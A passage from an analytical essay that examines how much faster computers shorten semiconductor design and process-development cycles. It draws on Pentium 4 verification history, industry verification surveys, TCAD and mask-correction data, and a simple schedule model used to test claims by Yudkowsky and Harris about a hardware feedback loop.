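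This back-and-forth is a likely place for slow processors to hold up a project, and Intel's choice of computers supports the idea. Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput* says design jobs take from a few seconds to several days. For jobs on the critical path (the work that determines when the project finishes), Intel recommends servers with 32 fast cores over servers with more cores, for a gain of up to 14% per core. For large batches of tests, it recommends 64 cores, which complete up to 75% more logic simulation per server. Intel sells both kinds, but it has little reason to give up half the cores for a 14% gain per core unless some engineers are waiting for a single job.

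### Why testing never finishes

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A million machines, each testing a billion inputs per second, would need about 10^16 years to try them all. A processor is much harder to test exhaustively, because what it does also depends on what it has stored. With only 1,000 bits of storage, it could be in about 10^301 states, and real processors have millions of bits.

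Engineers therefore list conditions that the tests should produce at least once, such as an error arriving while a queue is full. Coverage is the fraction of these conditions that the tests have produced. Bentley reports that the Pentium 4 team tracked almost 2.5 million conditions within individual units of the chip and more than 250,000 involving several units. By tapeout, the tests had produced almost 90% of the single-unit conditions and 75% of the multi-unit ones. The team judged whether it was ready from coverage, the number of cycles run and the bugs it was still finding.

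More compute lets simulation cover more cases, but some bugs are still too rare for it to find. One bug that Intel found by proof affected multiplication, and random inputs would have triggered it about once in 5 × 10^20 tries. At its busiest, the team simulated about six billion cycles a week. If every cycle had tested a random multiplication, the bug would have taken about 1.6 billion years to appear. Doubling the number of computers would have cut this to 800 million years.

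Even complete coverage wouldn't guarantee a working product. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a design can reach its coverage targets, pass its proofs and boot its software in emulation, and the product can still fail when its parts interact in real use.

More compute therefore gives a team more confidence in its design, but a project has no fixed amount of simulation to complete, which weakens the link between compute and development time. A team that lost half its machines wouldn't have to take twice as long. It could tape out on the same day with less confidence, and perhaps face problems later. Likewise, a team with faster machines can simulate more instead of finishing sooner. Nvidia, which is moving its design work onto its own Vera processor, expects shorter runs, but also more validation within the same development time.

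### The Pentium 4, and two later designs

Intel began writing the Pentium 4's detailed logic code in late 1996, taped out in December 1999 and launched the chip in November 2000, at speeds of up to 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles per second. By tapeout, Bentley writes, his team had simulated 238 billion cycles on a pool that had grown to several thousand computers. The finished chip gets through that many in two minutes and 39 seconds. (He gives two minutes for a 1 GHz processor, but at that speed it would be four.)

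A model of the full Pentium 4 ran at 3 to 5 cycles per second on Intel's Pentium III machines. The table compares this speed with those of XiangShan and the emulated AI design. The last column assumes a clock of 1.5 GHz for the Pentium 4 and 2 GHz for the others.

| Design | Simulated on | Cycles per second | Time to simulate one second of operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentium 4 | old IBM workstations | 0.5–0.6 | 80–95 years |
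| Pentium 4 | Pentium III machines | 3–5 | 10–16 years |
| Pentium 4 | Pentium 4 machines | about 15 | 3 years |
| XiangShan | desktop computer, Verilator | about 900 | 26 days |
| XiangShan | desktop computer, GSIM | about 6,600 | 3.5 days |
| Billion-gate AI design | Palladium Z3 emulator | 185,000 or more | 3 hours or less |

The first three rows are the more informative about progress in hardware, because they show one company simulating one chip on successive computers. Machines containing the new Pentium 4 ran its model three to five times as fast as the Pentium III machines that Intel had mostly been using by the end of the project. This substantial speedup is the first half of the feedback loop. The jump from the Pentium 4 to XiangShan doesn't measure hardware progress, because the simulators are different and the models may differ in detail.

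The second half, from faster simulation to an earlier chip, is much less clear. Bentley says that the computers were busy more than 90% of the time, day and night, but also that his team's methods kept validation off the critical path to tapeout. Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean a shortage, because a team that generates its tests at random can fill any number of computers without anyone waiting for the last test to finish. The logic code was largely complete by mid-1998, apart from fixing bugs and reworking slow paths, and tapeout came about 18 months later. So work on circuit timing may have affected the tapeout date more than logic simulation did, as Harris's example of critical paths would suggest.

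The team was short of people. It started with ten experienced engineers, hired about 60 more in two years, and at one stage spent a quarter of its effort on recruiting. Of the 7,855 bugs recorded before tapeout, tests in simulation caught 5,809, and engineers caught 1,554 by reading the code.

### Waiting for machines or for people

Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, regularly surveys chip engineers with the Wilson Research Group. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGA designs. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Among the engineers working on custom chips, 5% reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version from the factory was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*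 (2026), a blog post by Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, Harry Foster.

According to Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, a software vendor's summary, the previous survey found that 75% of custom-chip projects were late and that verification engineers spent 47% of their time debugging. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) gives that survey's sample size as 597.

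The trend in first-silicon success is less certain than it looks. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that the rate had historically been around 30%. But Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so earlier results aren't strictly comparable with later ones. The 2024 and 2026 results should be comparable with each other, although the 2024 report describes its sample as drawn from industry lists, which was supposedly the old method. The 2026 sample also includes many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right the first time.

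Debugging is mostly human work. An engineer looks at a failed test, works backwards through the signals and decides whether the design or the test is wrong. A faster simulator helps by reproducing the failure sooner, but it doesn't do the reasoning. (Debugging is also among the leading uses that engineers have found for AI in verification, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026).)

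It is less clear how much time goes into running simulations. Emami and colleagues write that developers spend "as much as 24%" of development time on it, while *CCSS* (2025), a paper on simulation hardware, gives "over 24%". These are presumably the same figure, presented as a maximum in one paper and a minimum in the other. If the figure is right and nobody does anything else while simulations run, doubling simulation speed would shorten a project by 12%, and halving it would lengthen the project by 24%. These changes are far smaller than Harris expected, which was that the length of the cycle would scale closely with compute. The true effect of logic simulation is probably smaller still, since engineers can work on other things while tests run, but the 24% may leave out time spent waiting for layout and timing analysis.

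Other evidence suggests that people are the scarcer resource. SemiWiki reports that the number of verification engineers in the survey rose by 144% between 2014 and 2022, and the number of design engineers by 50%. Companies were meeting the growing work with staff as well as computers. An executive at Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. In the same article, an executive at Synopsys, another supplier of design software, said that 70% of respins (revisions after manufacture) come from design errors due to changes in the specification. Running the same tests faster won't reveal that engineers have misunderstood what the chip is supposed to do.

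Siemens EDA warns against blaming the fall in first-silicon success on any single cause, including a shortage of engineers. That seems right, and the survey doesn't rule out compute as one cause. But the survey offers little support for the claim that verification is mostly waiting for machines.

### What designers do when compute is short

Engineers have never had enough compute to simulate everything they want to, so they already have many ways to get by with less. The most obvious is to simulate only part of the chip. The Pentium 4 team divided the design into six clusters and built a separate test environment for each. The cluster models ran much faster than the full-chip model, and by Bentley's count the team found 3,411 bugs with them, compared with 2,398 with the full-chip model. However, the team had to build and maintain the extra environments, and testing a cluster alone cannot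 reveal faults in how it works with the others.

Another option is to simulate only part of a program. To run a standard set of performance tests on XiangShan, Chen and colleagues picked segments of 40 million instructions and started each from a saved state. This also splits one long run into many short ones, which can run on separate machines. It misses anything that happens outside the chosen segments.

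Better software can also substitute for better hardware. GSIM booted Linux on XiangShan 7.3 times as fast as single-threaded Verilator on the same desktop computer, a gain equivalent to nearly three doublings of compute. But few people can write such programs, and Harris said the same of parallel software.

Designers can also change the chip. They can reuse blocks from earlier products, which need less testing. This is one reason most of the code in a large chip is not new, but a reused block may be larger or slower than one made for the purpose. Designers can also fill the chip with copies of a small core, as Harris suggested, but the chip will then be worse at tasks that don't divide among cores.

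Wider safety margins make a chip slower. Suppose timing analysis gives 0.40 nanoseconds for the slowest path on a chip. If engineers trust that figure to within 5%, they can set the clock at 2.38 GHz. If a cruder analysis is accurate only to within 10%, they have to set it at 2.27 GHz. The chip still comes out on time with the planned number of transistors, but it runs about 5% slower.

Testing less is riskier, because engineers tend to leave out whatever is slow to simulate, and bugs there can go unnoticed. In the Pentium 4's main test suite, engineers had set up memory to avoid certain time-consuming faults, because the simulation ran at only three cycles per second. The team later measured that the suite had exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the chip's microcode, its built-in low-level instructions. After the engineers changed the tests to reach the rest, they found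 several bugs.

A company can also find remaining bugs by manufacturing the chip and testing it. A real chip runs faster than any simulator. In its first three minutes of operation, a Pentium 4 runs more cycles than its designers simulated in three years. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, or corrected versions of the chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering. But engineers can see very little of what happens inside a finished chip, and every correction adds months.

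## How far does better manufacturing depend on simulation?

Denser chips depend on process development, and process engineers use computers to study transistors that nobody has built yet and to work out the shapes on the masks. Harris left this out of his estimate by assuming that compute had no effect on process development. But engineers also have to make wafers and see what went wrong, and each attempt can take months.

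### From blocks of silicon to single atoms

TCAD (technology computer-aided design) is the simulation of transistors and the steps used to make them. An engineer describes a transistor's shape and materials, and the program calculates how much current flows at a given voltage.

Until about 2012, leading processors used flat transistors, and a single cross-section showed almost everything that mattered. To simulate a transistor, a program divides the cross-section into small blocks. The voltage in each block depends on the electric charge in and around it, and the charge moves in response to the voltage, so the program recalculates each in turn until they are consistent. A workstation could do this in minutes to hours, according to *Moore's Law – Not Dead – and Intel's Use of HPC to Keep it Alive* (Stettler and Krishnapura, 2016).

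In newer transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, wraps around three or four sides of the silicon. The program therefore has to divide a whole volume into blocks, not just a cross-section. With 200 blocks along each side, that means 8 million blocks instead of 40,000.

Simulating smaller devices also requires different physics. In a silicon wire a few nanometers thick, electrons behave noticeably like waves, and one stray atom can distort the current. The program then has to represent every atom and its orbitals (the states that electrons can occupy around it) and solve Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. A wire 5 nanometers wide, 5 high and 30 long contains about 37,500 atoms. At ten orbitals per atom, the program has to solve for 375,000 unknowns at many electron energies, then repeat the calculation until the charge and voltage agree.

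### Fifteen years in a day

One basic output of these simulations is a curve of current against voltage, with at least ten points. Stettler and Krishnapura, who both worked at Intel, write that a ten-point curve for one atom-by-atom case would take nearly 15 years on a single processor core but takes about a day on 20,000 cores.

Fifteen years is about 131,500 hours, so 20,000 cores would finish in 6.6 hours if the work divided perfectly. Taking 24 hours means that they ran at roughly 27% efficiency, given the rounded figures, presumably because they spent much of their time exchanging results and waiting for each other. The machine was still about 5,500 times as fast as one core. That is far better than logic simulation, where Emami and colleagues used thousands of cores to run less than three times as fast as ordinary servers. The points on the curve are largely separate calculations, and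 so are the different electron energies within each point. For this kind of physics, Yudkowsky was right that a company can make up for slow processors by using more of them.

With half the cores, the curve would take two days if efficiency stayed at 27%, or about 31 hours if the extra 17.4 hours didn't depend on the number of cores. Either delay is trivial for one curve, but it matters more if engineers need hundreds of curves or have to see each result before choosing the next device to simulate.

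The article makes a much stronger claim, that without supercomputers "living up to Moore's Law would become impossible". Stettler directed process modeling at Intel, so he knew the work firsthand. But Intel was also selling the processors in those supercomputers, and the article promotes Intel's products for building them. The atom-by-atom example is about possible future transistors, not the ones Intel was making at the time.

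If these simulations ran short of compute, Intel could have reassigned machines from chip design. The cluster it built for the TCAD team had 31,104 cores, about 3% of the roughly one million it used for chip design. Even with this cluster, Intel's next node, 10 nm, arrived years late.

### Why the mask doesn't look like the chip

Lithography is the printing step of chipmaking. A machine projects a reduced image of a mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a material that reacts to light. Light spreads out as it leaves the mask, and the finest details spread it most widely. The machine's optics can't collect all of this light, so the image lacks them. Corners come out rounded, lines come out too short, and the width of a line depends on what is next to it.

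*A methodology of integrated post tape-out flow* (Hung, 2005) reported that features were already less than half the wavelength of the light that printed them, and that chips would be almost impossible to make without correction. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers instead of 193, but features have shrunk too. In *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*, Nvidia vice president Vivek Singh told DCD that even a $300 million "camera" doesn't have the required resolution.

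Engineers therefore print from a distorted mask, whose image blurs into roughly the right pattern. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe how software finds the distortion:

1. It cuts the edges of every shape on the mask into short segments.
2. It simulates the image that the mask would produce and predicts where the edges will form in the resist.
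3. For each segment, it measures the distance between the predicted edge and the intended one.
4. It proposes moving the segment to reduce the error, allowing for how strongly the printed edge responds to changes in the mask.
5. It rejects any move that would make the mask itself impossible to manufacture, for example by leaving too narrow a gap.
6. It goes back to step 2 with the new mask.

The software has to adjust the segments over several rounds because moving one also changes the image of its neighbors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained an AI model on conventional runs that had 16 rounds.

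The amount of calculation grows faster than the number of transistors because several factors multiply. A denser chip has more shapes, and each needs a finer simulation because smaller shapes tolerate only smaller errors. If a new node has twice as many shapes and needs four times as many grid points for each, it takes eight times as much calculation. From around the 22 nm node, manufacturers also had to split the pattern of some layers among two, three or four masks, each with its own correction. At the smallest sizes, the thickness of the mask affects the light, so the software also needs a more detailed physical model.

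Masks with curved shapes print even better, but the most rigorous way to calculate them typically takes about ten times as much computing as ordinary correction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that this is still too slow for widespread use in volume production with EUV. So when compute is short, a chipmaker may use a simpler mask and accept worse printing rather than wait longer for a better mask.

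Unlike a long logic simulation, mask correction is easy to split into separate jobs, because each shape affects only the image close to it. According to Krishnapura and colleagues' 2009 slides, Intel split each complex layer into 16,000 to 23,000 jobs. The slides also show how better chips speed up this work. In a 2006 test, 30 servers took 11 minutes and 41 seconds to run a set of correction jobs. In early 2009, six servers with newer Intel processors took 10 minutes and 25 seconds for what appears to be the same work, and used about a quarter of the power.

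### Growing as fast as Moore's law

Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*, report that Intel's computing capacity for tapeout, which is mostly mask correction, grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024. That is about 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years, the same pace at which transistor counts grew under Moore's law.

The match may be partly coincidence, since capacity also depends on how many chips Intel was designing and how much it wanted to spend. But Intel tied the growth to its nodes. It built seven generations of this computing system, from one for the 45 nm node to one for 20A and 18A. The record suggests that engineers needed exponentially more computation to keep progress at its usual rate, not that the extra computation sped it up. Capacity growth then slowed to 11% in 2023 and 9% in 2024, which could reflect lower demand, tighter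 budgets or both.

Chipmakers have recently begun moving mask correction from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs, the highly parallel processors that also run AI. This is a literal case of the feedback loop, because TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs and now uses them to help make masks. Nvidia released its mask correction software, cuLitho, in 2023. Nvidia (2024) estimated that correcting a typical set of masks takes 30 million or more CPU hours, and announced that TSMC was moving the software into production.

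Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and imec, explain why the change required so much new software. Simulating the image often takes about half of the running time. Even if a GPU did that part instantly, the whole job could run at most twice as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Most of the other half is geometry, such as finding which edges cross or lie too close together. This work is hard to do efficiently on a GPU, and Nvidia had to rewrite nearly all of it.

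The table shows the gains over CPUs. "Focus correction" means adjusting the mask so that it also prints well when the image is slightly out of focus.

| Work | Gain over CPUs |
| --- | --- |
| Tests with TSMC and Synopsys, curved masks (2024) | 45 times as fast |
| Tests with TSMC and Synopsys, straight-edged masks (2024) | nearly 60 times as fast |
| 25 layouts for imec's 3 nm node (2026) | 34 times as fast, or 57 with AI |
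| The same layouts with focus correction | 14 times as fast, or 24 with AI |
| TSMC's use of cuLitho (2026) | 20–50% better cost effectiveness or cycle time |

In the imec tests, the AI model predicts a good starting mask, which halves the number of rounds. The speed-ups don't include the time needed to train the model.

The last row comes from Nvidia (2026), which says that TSMC uses cuLitho and that the total cost of ownership stays the same. Nvidia doesn't explain why this gain is so much smaller than the speed-ups in tests. Price is probably part of the reason, because a GPU system costs far more than an ordinary server. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that computing costs per layer fall by a factor of only 5.7 when the work runs 57 times as fast. TSMC's figure may also include parts of the job that didn't speed up. It is a better guide than the tests to what a manufacturer gains,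 but it covers only mask correction, not the development of a whole node.

### More calculation, better printing

The imec experiment is more informative about the feedback loop than the speed-ups are, because it tested the effect of the extra computing on real wafers. The team used some of the saved compute for focus correction, which made the job about 2.4 times as long. It left this correction out of the CPU masks because it considered the computation impractical on CPUs. Imec then printed wafers with both kinds of mask.

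In sharp focus, the two kinds of mask printed about equally well. But with the new masks, the range of focus over which the pattern printed acceptably grew from 59 to 80 nanometers, and the average error in feature width fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometers. The extra calculation made the printing more reliable. It didn't make the transistors smaller, although a wider margin for error might make it easier for a manufacturer to bring a dense process into production.

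"Prohibitively expensive" refers to money, though. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a factory correcting 30 full layers a day would need 40,690 CPU servers without focus correction. If adding focus correction slowed CPUs as much as it slowed GPUs, the factory would need nearly 100,000. A manufacturer without GPUs could still make chips, but it would have to choose between a huge computing bill and less tolerant masks.

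By the same estimate, servers that process 30 layers a day could calculate the masks for a finished design with 80 masks (an invented but plausible number) in less than three days, if they did no other work. The wafers then spend months in the factory. Mask correction is more likely to cause delays while a node is still in development. Nvidia said in 2024 that many changes to the process force engineers to redo the correction, which creates bottlenecks in development. It gave no figure for the time lost, and it had a product to sell, but the claim is plausible because a team can face the same wait after each change.

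### What computers cannot hurry

According to SemiWiki, development of a node starts with simulation and then moves to test chips. Most of the waiting happens during the test-chip stage. SemiWiki puts the cost of research and development at nearly $10 billion per node for the 3 nm and 2 nm generations.

At the 40 nm node and older ones, a batch of wafers typically went through 200 to 500 process steps. At 16 nm and below, it may go through 1,000 to 2,000, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026). If one pass takes three to four months and new nodes arrive every three years, engineers have time for only nine to twelve complete passes, one after another. They can run many wafers at once and test a few steps separately, but some faults appear only in a finished wafer, because a late step damages what an early one made.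 At the same pace per step, a complete pass with 2,000 steps takes four times as long as one with 500.

Defects are the other reason why long processes are hard to perfect. If each of 2,000 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, only about 14% of the chips survive, compared with about 82% if each step ruins one in ten thousand. Engineers have to find the bad steps by inspecting real wafers. Computers help them analyze the results, since a single batch can produce hundreds of gigabytes of measurements and images. Harris's colleague with the electron microscope was doing an early version of this inspection.

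A node may also need manufacturing equipment that doesn't exist yet. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the EUV machines, shipped its first research models in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start volume production with EUV until about 2019. ASML, Intel, Samsung and TSMC now all support a move to larger masks, 6 by 12 inches, so that the newest EUV machines can print a large processor without stitching two images together. Even with their support, the change may take years, as Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*.

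Engineers can sometimes manage with an older machine. Chinese manufacturers, for example, have approached the 5 nm class without EUV by printing layers in several passes. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that this method leads to bigger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times, and that experts doubt going further would make economic sense.

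The chipmaker then has to build a factory. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, more than four years later. The plant used a process already running in Taiwan, so the delay did not come from inventing a new one.

Some of these delays overlap with chip design. In November 2026 TSMC released version 0.9 of the A14 design kit, which contains the rules and transistor models that customers need to design chips for the node. According to Shilov's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), this means the process is generally ready for design and production. TSMC plans to start production in 2028, so customers have at least a year to prepare designs. Even a variant of an existing node needs a long lead time. Intel began volume production on its 18A node in 2025. For 18A-PT, a version of 18A for stacked chips, it plans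 "risk production", the first limited manufacturing run, in 2028, according to *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*.

### Fewer wafers, but not none

Simulation can still speed up development if it saves some of the passes through the factory. In 2009 the industry's official forecast called it one of the few methods that could reduce both the time and the cost of development, in ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2009). (ITRS stands for the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.)

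*モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), a report from Japan's electronics industry association, JEITA, describes a survey of 141 TCAD users. For projects where TCAD had worked well, the users estimated that it had cut development time by an average of 30% and cost by 27%. The Japanese users reported that it had saved a little over a quarter of their test wafers and test runs.

A 30% saving means the same projects would have taken 43% longer without TCAD. This is a substantial effect, but the estimate was made from memory and covers only successful cases. It also compares TCAD with no TCAD. A team with half as much compute could drop its least useful simulations first, so it would probably lose much less than half of the benefit. But transistors were flat in 2008, and engineers may depend more on simulation now.

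JEITA had asked Japanese users the same question in 2002, and the savings had hardly changed. JEITA interpreted this to mean that simulation had improved just enough to keep up with more difficult transistors. Computers became several times faster between the two surveys, so if JEITA is right, engineers needed much of that extra speed just to keep saving the same share of their time.

Better computers would not have fixed every complaint users had about TCAD, either. The most common complaint in Japan, at 39%, was that simulations gave unnatural results, and JEITA concluded that the models had to become more accurate. For example, models at the time could not predict how rough the edges of printed lines would be. Defects and yield accounted for 5% of the cases in which TCAD had helped, but 19% of what users hoped it would do.

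Some simulations have since become much faster. Nvidia reported in 2026 that TSMC now runs chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times as fast on average. Jeff Wu, who directs TCAD at TSMC, told Nvidia that GPUs would "expedite process development" by simulating manufacturing steps and devices at lower cost. Neither company has published how much sooner a node arrives as a result.

The best-measured case is a single manufacturing step, etching a deep, narrow hole with plasma. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, studied how engineers find a recipe for this step. A recipe is a combination of settings such as pressure, power and temperature. There may be trillions of combinations, but engineers typically test about a hundred because each test on a real wafer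 costs more than $1,000.

The team turned the problem into a contest in which six process engineers and three computer algorithms submitted recipes, got back the results, and tried to reach the target at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch submitted. The best engineer needed $105,000. The algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, reached the target for less in only 13 of 300 attempts. When the researchers let one of the failed attempts continue, it eventually succeeded at a cost of $739,000.

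Collaboration worked much better. When the best engineer did the rough tuning and the best algorithm took over at the right moment, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half of what the engineer needed alone. An algorithm that took over too early searched without direction, while waiting too long meant the engineer had already spent money on poor guesses. Collaboration may have saved less time than money, because the algorithms submitted one recipe at a time and the engineers averaged four per batch.

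The contest took place in a simulator because real wafers would have cost too much and varied too unpredictably, so it doesn't prove what would happen in a factory. But it does help separate the benefit of choosing better experiments from the benefit of computing faster. The algorithm saved money by choosing better experiments, and it was limited by a lack of results to learn from. A computer ten times as fast would have chosen the next recipe sooner, but in a factory, engineers would still have to etch a wafer to test it.

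## Why would design cycles stay the same length while chips grow more complex?

In his comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Harris offered as historical evidence that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Faster computers would explain this if they did the extra simulation without adding time. But cycles would also have stayed the same length if companies fixed their release dates and then bought whatever they needed to meet them.

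### How long design cycles have lasted

Companies rarely publish when they started a design. But *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a history of Intel's design software by several of its former engineers, mentions when work on three older Intel processors was under way. The table adds the Pentium 4, counting from when Intel began writing its detailed logic code.

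| Processor | Design under way | Launch | Time to launch | Transistors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 386 | 1982 | 1985 | about 3 years | 275,000 |
| 486 | 1986 | 1989 | about 3 years | 1.2 million |
| Pentium | by summer 1990 | 1993 | at least 2.5 years | 3.1 million |
| Pentium 4 | late 1996 | 2000 | about 4 years | 42 million |

The number of transistors grew 153-fold, while the time to launch grew by about a third, or by two thirds if the Pentium 4 took five years, as Brown and Linden wrote. So Harris was a little generous, but cycles lengthened very little compared with the growth in complexity.

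These times include the work after tapeout. A rule of thumb from the early 1990s, preserved on Yarchive, was that an ambitious new chip took 9 to 12 months to go from tapeout to production-quality parts. The Pentium 4 took 11 months. Subtracting a year from each project leaves roughly two years of design for the 386 and three for the Pentium 4.

The evidence for other companies is worse. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001), a chapter of the industry's official roadmap, puts design and verification cycles at "months or years, with high uncertainty", and ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) repeats the phrase. The phrase is so vague that it would still be true if cycles had doubled.

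Surveys usually record whether a project was late rather than how long it took. In 2020, 68% of custom-chip projects were behind schedule, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*. *Slashing R&D Waste*, an undated edacentrum paper promoting better project management, puts the figure at 85% and the average overrun at more than half the planned time. At that rate, a project planned for two years would take more than three. Yudkowsky expected a shift of only one month, which nobody could detect in data like these.

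### What grew instead

Suppose simulation had taken just 10% of the 386's three-year design cycle, and that the work grew in proportion to the number of transistors. On the same computers, simulating the Pentium 4 would have taken 46 years. Something must have grown to keep design cycles short, and compute is only one candidate.

Companies hired more engineers. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, drawing on a survey of 1,738 engineers, reports that staffing on the average custom-chip project peaked at 7.8 design engineers and 4.8 verification engineers in 2007, and at 10.5 and 11.6 in 2016. The total grew 75% in nine years, while Moore's law would have multiplied the transistors by about 23. The comparison is loose because the average includes many small chips. But Gelsinger and colleagues also write that Intel could not have kept up by hiring exponentially more engineers. The 486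 had four times as many transistors as the 386, and its team grew to only about 100 people.

Engineers also designed less of each chip from scratch. Ron Collett, who ran a company that measured design productivity, had data on 1,200 projects at more than 35 companies. Design & Reuse's *Effort behind reusing IP blocks is underestimated* (2007) reports that he found the benefit of reusing old blocks had more than doubled in ten years, and that projects with more reuse tended to be shorter. Productivity still did not keep up with complexity, and Collett called larger teams the industry's "escape hatch" in *The rise and fall of productivity* (2010).

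Better methods probably mattered most. Intel's engineers translated the 286's logic code into circuit diagrams by hand, but for the 486, software turned the code for the control logic directly into a finished layout. ITRS estimated in 2011 that the hardware design of a chip for portable devices cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the improvements in design technology since 1993. This 300-fold difference exaggerates the benefit, since any company would have designed a simpler chip rather than pay $7.7 billion, but the benefit would be large even if the true factor were much smaller.

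Many of these methods needed more compute. Gelsinger and colleagues credit the growing computing power of design teams with "a very significant productivity gain" since the 1990s. Intel linked its engineers' workstations around the world, so that a team could run tests on other engineers' machines while those engineers slept. The engineers were also keen to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines, a direct example of the feedback loop. However, Gelsinger and colleagues don't separate the effect of the machines from that of the software, much of which they had built.

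### A simple model of the schedule

A model makes it easier to see what each side's claims imply. This one is an illustration, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named. Let

T = H + W/C

where T is the length of the design cycle and H is the time that more compute cannot shorten, such as deciding what the chip should do or working out why a test failed. W is the amount of calculation that the project has to wait for, and C is the compute available. C rises if the machines get faster, if the company buys more of them (and can use them together), or if programmers write a better simulator. Calculation that runs while people are busy with other things doesn't count towards W.

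In a hypothetical 36-month project, H is 27 months and W/C is 9. If W is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of transistors, doubling N doubles the simulation work when a is 1 and quadruples it when a is 2. The work would quadruple if both the work per simulated cycle and the number of cycles doubled. Gelsinger and colleagues write that checking the logic of a full processor "has grown non-linearly" with its size, which suggests that a is above 1, but they give no figure.

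If H stays the same, C must grow as fast as W to keep T constant. Under Moore's law, N grows 32-fold in ten years, so compute must grow 32-fold if a is 1, 181-fold if a is 1.5, and 1,024-fold if a is 2.

If compute stops growing while chips keep getting more complex, the design cycle soon becomes much longer. With a = 1, each doubling of N doubles simulation time, from 9 months to 18, 36 and then 72. The whole cycle grows from 36 months to 45, 63 and 99, and after ten years it would last 26 years. Even if simulation had started at only 5% of the schedule, the cycle would reach 92 months after ten years. A company that spends little of its schedule waiting for simulations can therefore withstand a brief shortage of compute, but not a long one during which its chips keep getting more complex.

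For smaller changes, what matters is the compute share of the schedule, s, which is the fraction of the cycle spent waiting for computers and nothing else:

s = (W/C)/T

If C rises by 1%, W/C falls by about 1%, so T falls by about s times 1%. In the example, s is 25%, so 4% more compute shortens the cycle by about 1%. For small changes, then, s is also the elasticity of the pace of design with respect to compute.

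If a large change multiplies compute by k, the new cycle is 1 − s + s/k times as long as the old one. Doubling compute shortens the cycle by a fraction s/2, while halving compute lengthens it by s, which is twice as much. No amount of compute can shorten the cycle by more than s.

Foster's survey allows a rough estimate of s. Verification took 55% of project time in 2016, and verification engineers spent 22% of their time creating tests and running simulations. Multiplying the two gives 12%. This includes time spent writing tests, which isn't waiting, but leaves out layout and timing analysis. It also counts only engineers' working time, so it misses delays from simulations that run overnight. The true share could be well above or below 12%, but it is very unlikely to be near 100%, since the same engineers spent 39% of their time debugging.

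### What the 2008 guesses imply

We can apply the model to Yudkowsky's guesses of 17 and 19 months by assuming that a design cycle lasted 18 months, the same as his normal doubling time, and that compute grew 100-fold in ten years.

With 100 times the compute, 99% of the waiting disappears. If that saves one month, engineers had been waiting for 1.01 of the 18 months, so s is 5.6%. With one hundredth of the compute, the waiting becomes 100 times as long. If that adds only one month, engineers had been waiting for about seven hours in the 18 months, so s is 0.056%.

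The two guesses differ by a factor of 100, though they look symmetrical. They are consistent only if a company can compensate for the lost speed by spending money or changing its designs. At a share of 5.6%, a company that did not adapt to the old computers would need 118 months per generation. To finish in 19, it would have to cut its simulation time by a factor of about 50. It could buy 50 times as many of the old machines, or buy seven times as many and cut the amount of simulation to a seventh. Yudkowsky expected Intel to buy more machines, so his guesses are consistent, but the 19-month figure depends almost entirely on how well that would work.

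Harris's claim that cycle length scales closely with compute would hold only if nearly all of the schedule were spent waiting for computers. For 100 times the compute to make cycles even 50 times shorter, s would have to be 99%. In a 36-month project, that would leave 11 days for everything engineers do without waiting for a computer.

The table shows how long a 36-month cycle would become, in months, if the company did nothing to compensate.

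| Compute share | Twice the compute | Half | 100 times | One hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.056% (Yudkowsky's guess for old computers) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 38 |
| 5.6% (his guess for future computers) | 35.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 236 |
| 12% (rough figure from Foster's survey) | 33.8 | 40.3 | 31.7 | 464 |
| 99% (Harris's claim, roughly) | 18.2 | 71.6 | 0.7 | 3,564 |

The enormous numbers in the last column, which are not forecasts, show that any company that lost this much compute would have to change how it worked, unless it had spent hardly any time waiting for computers.

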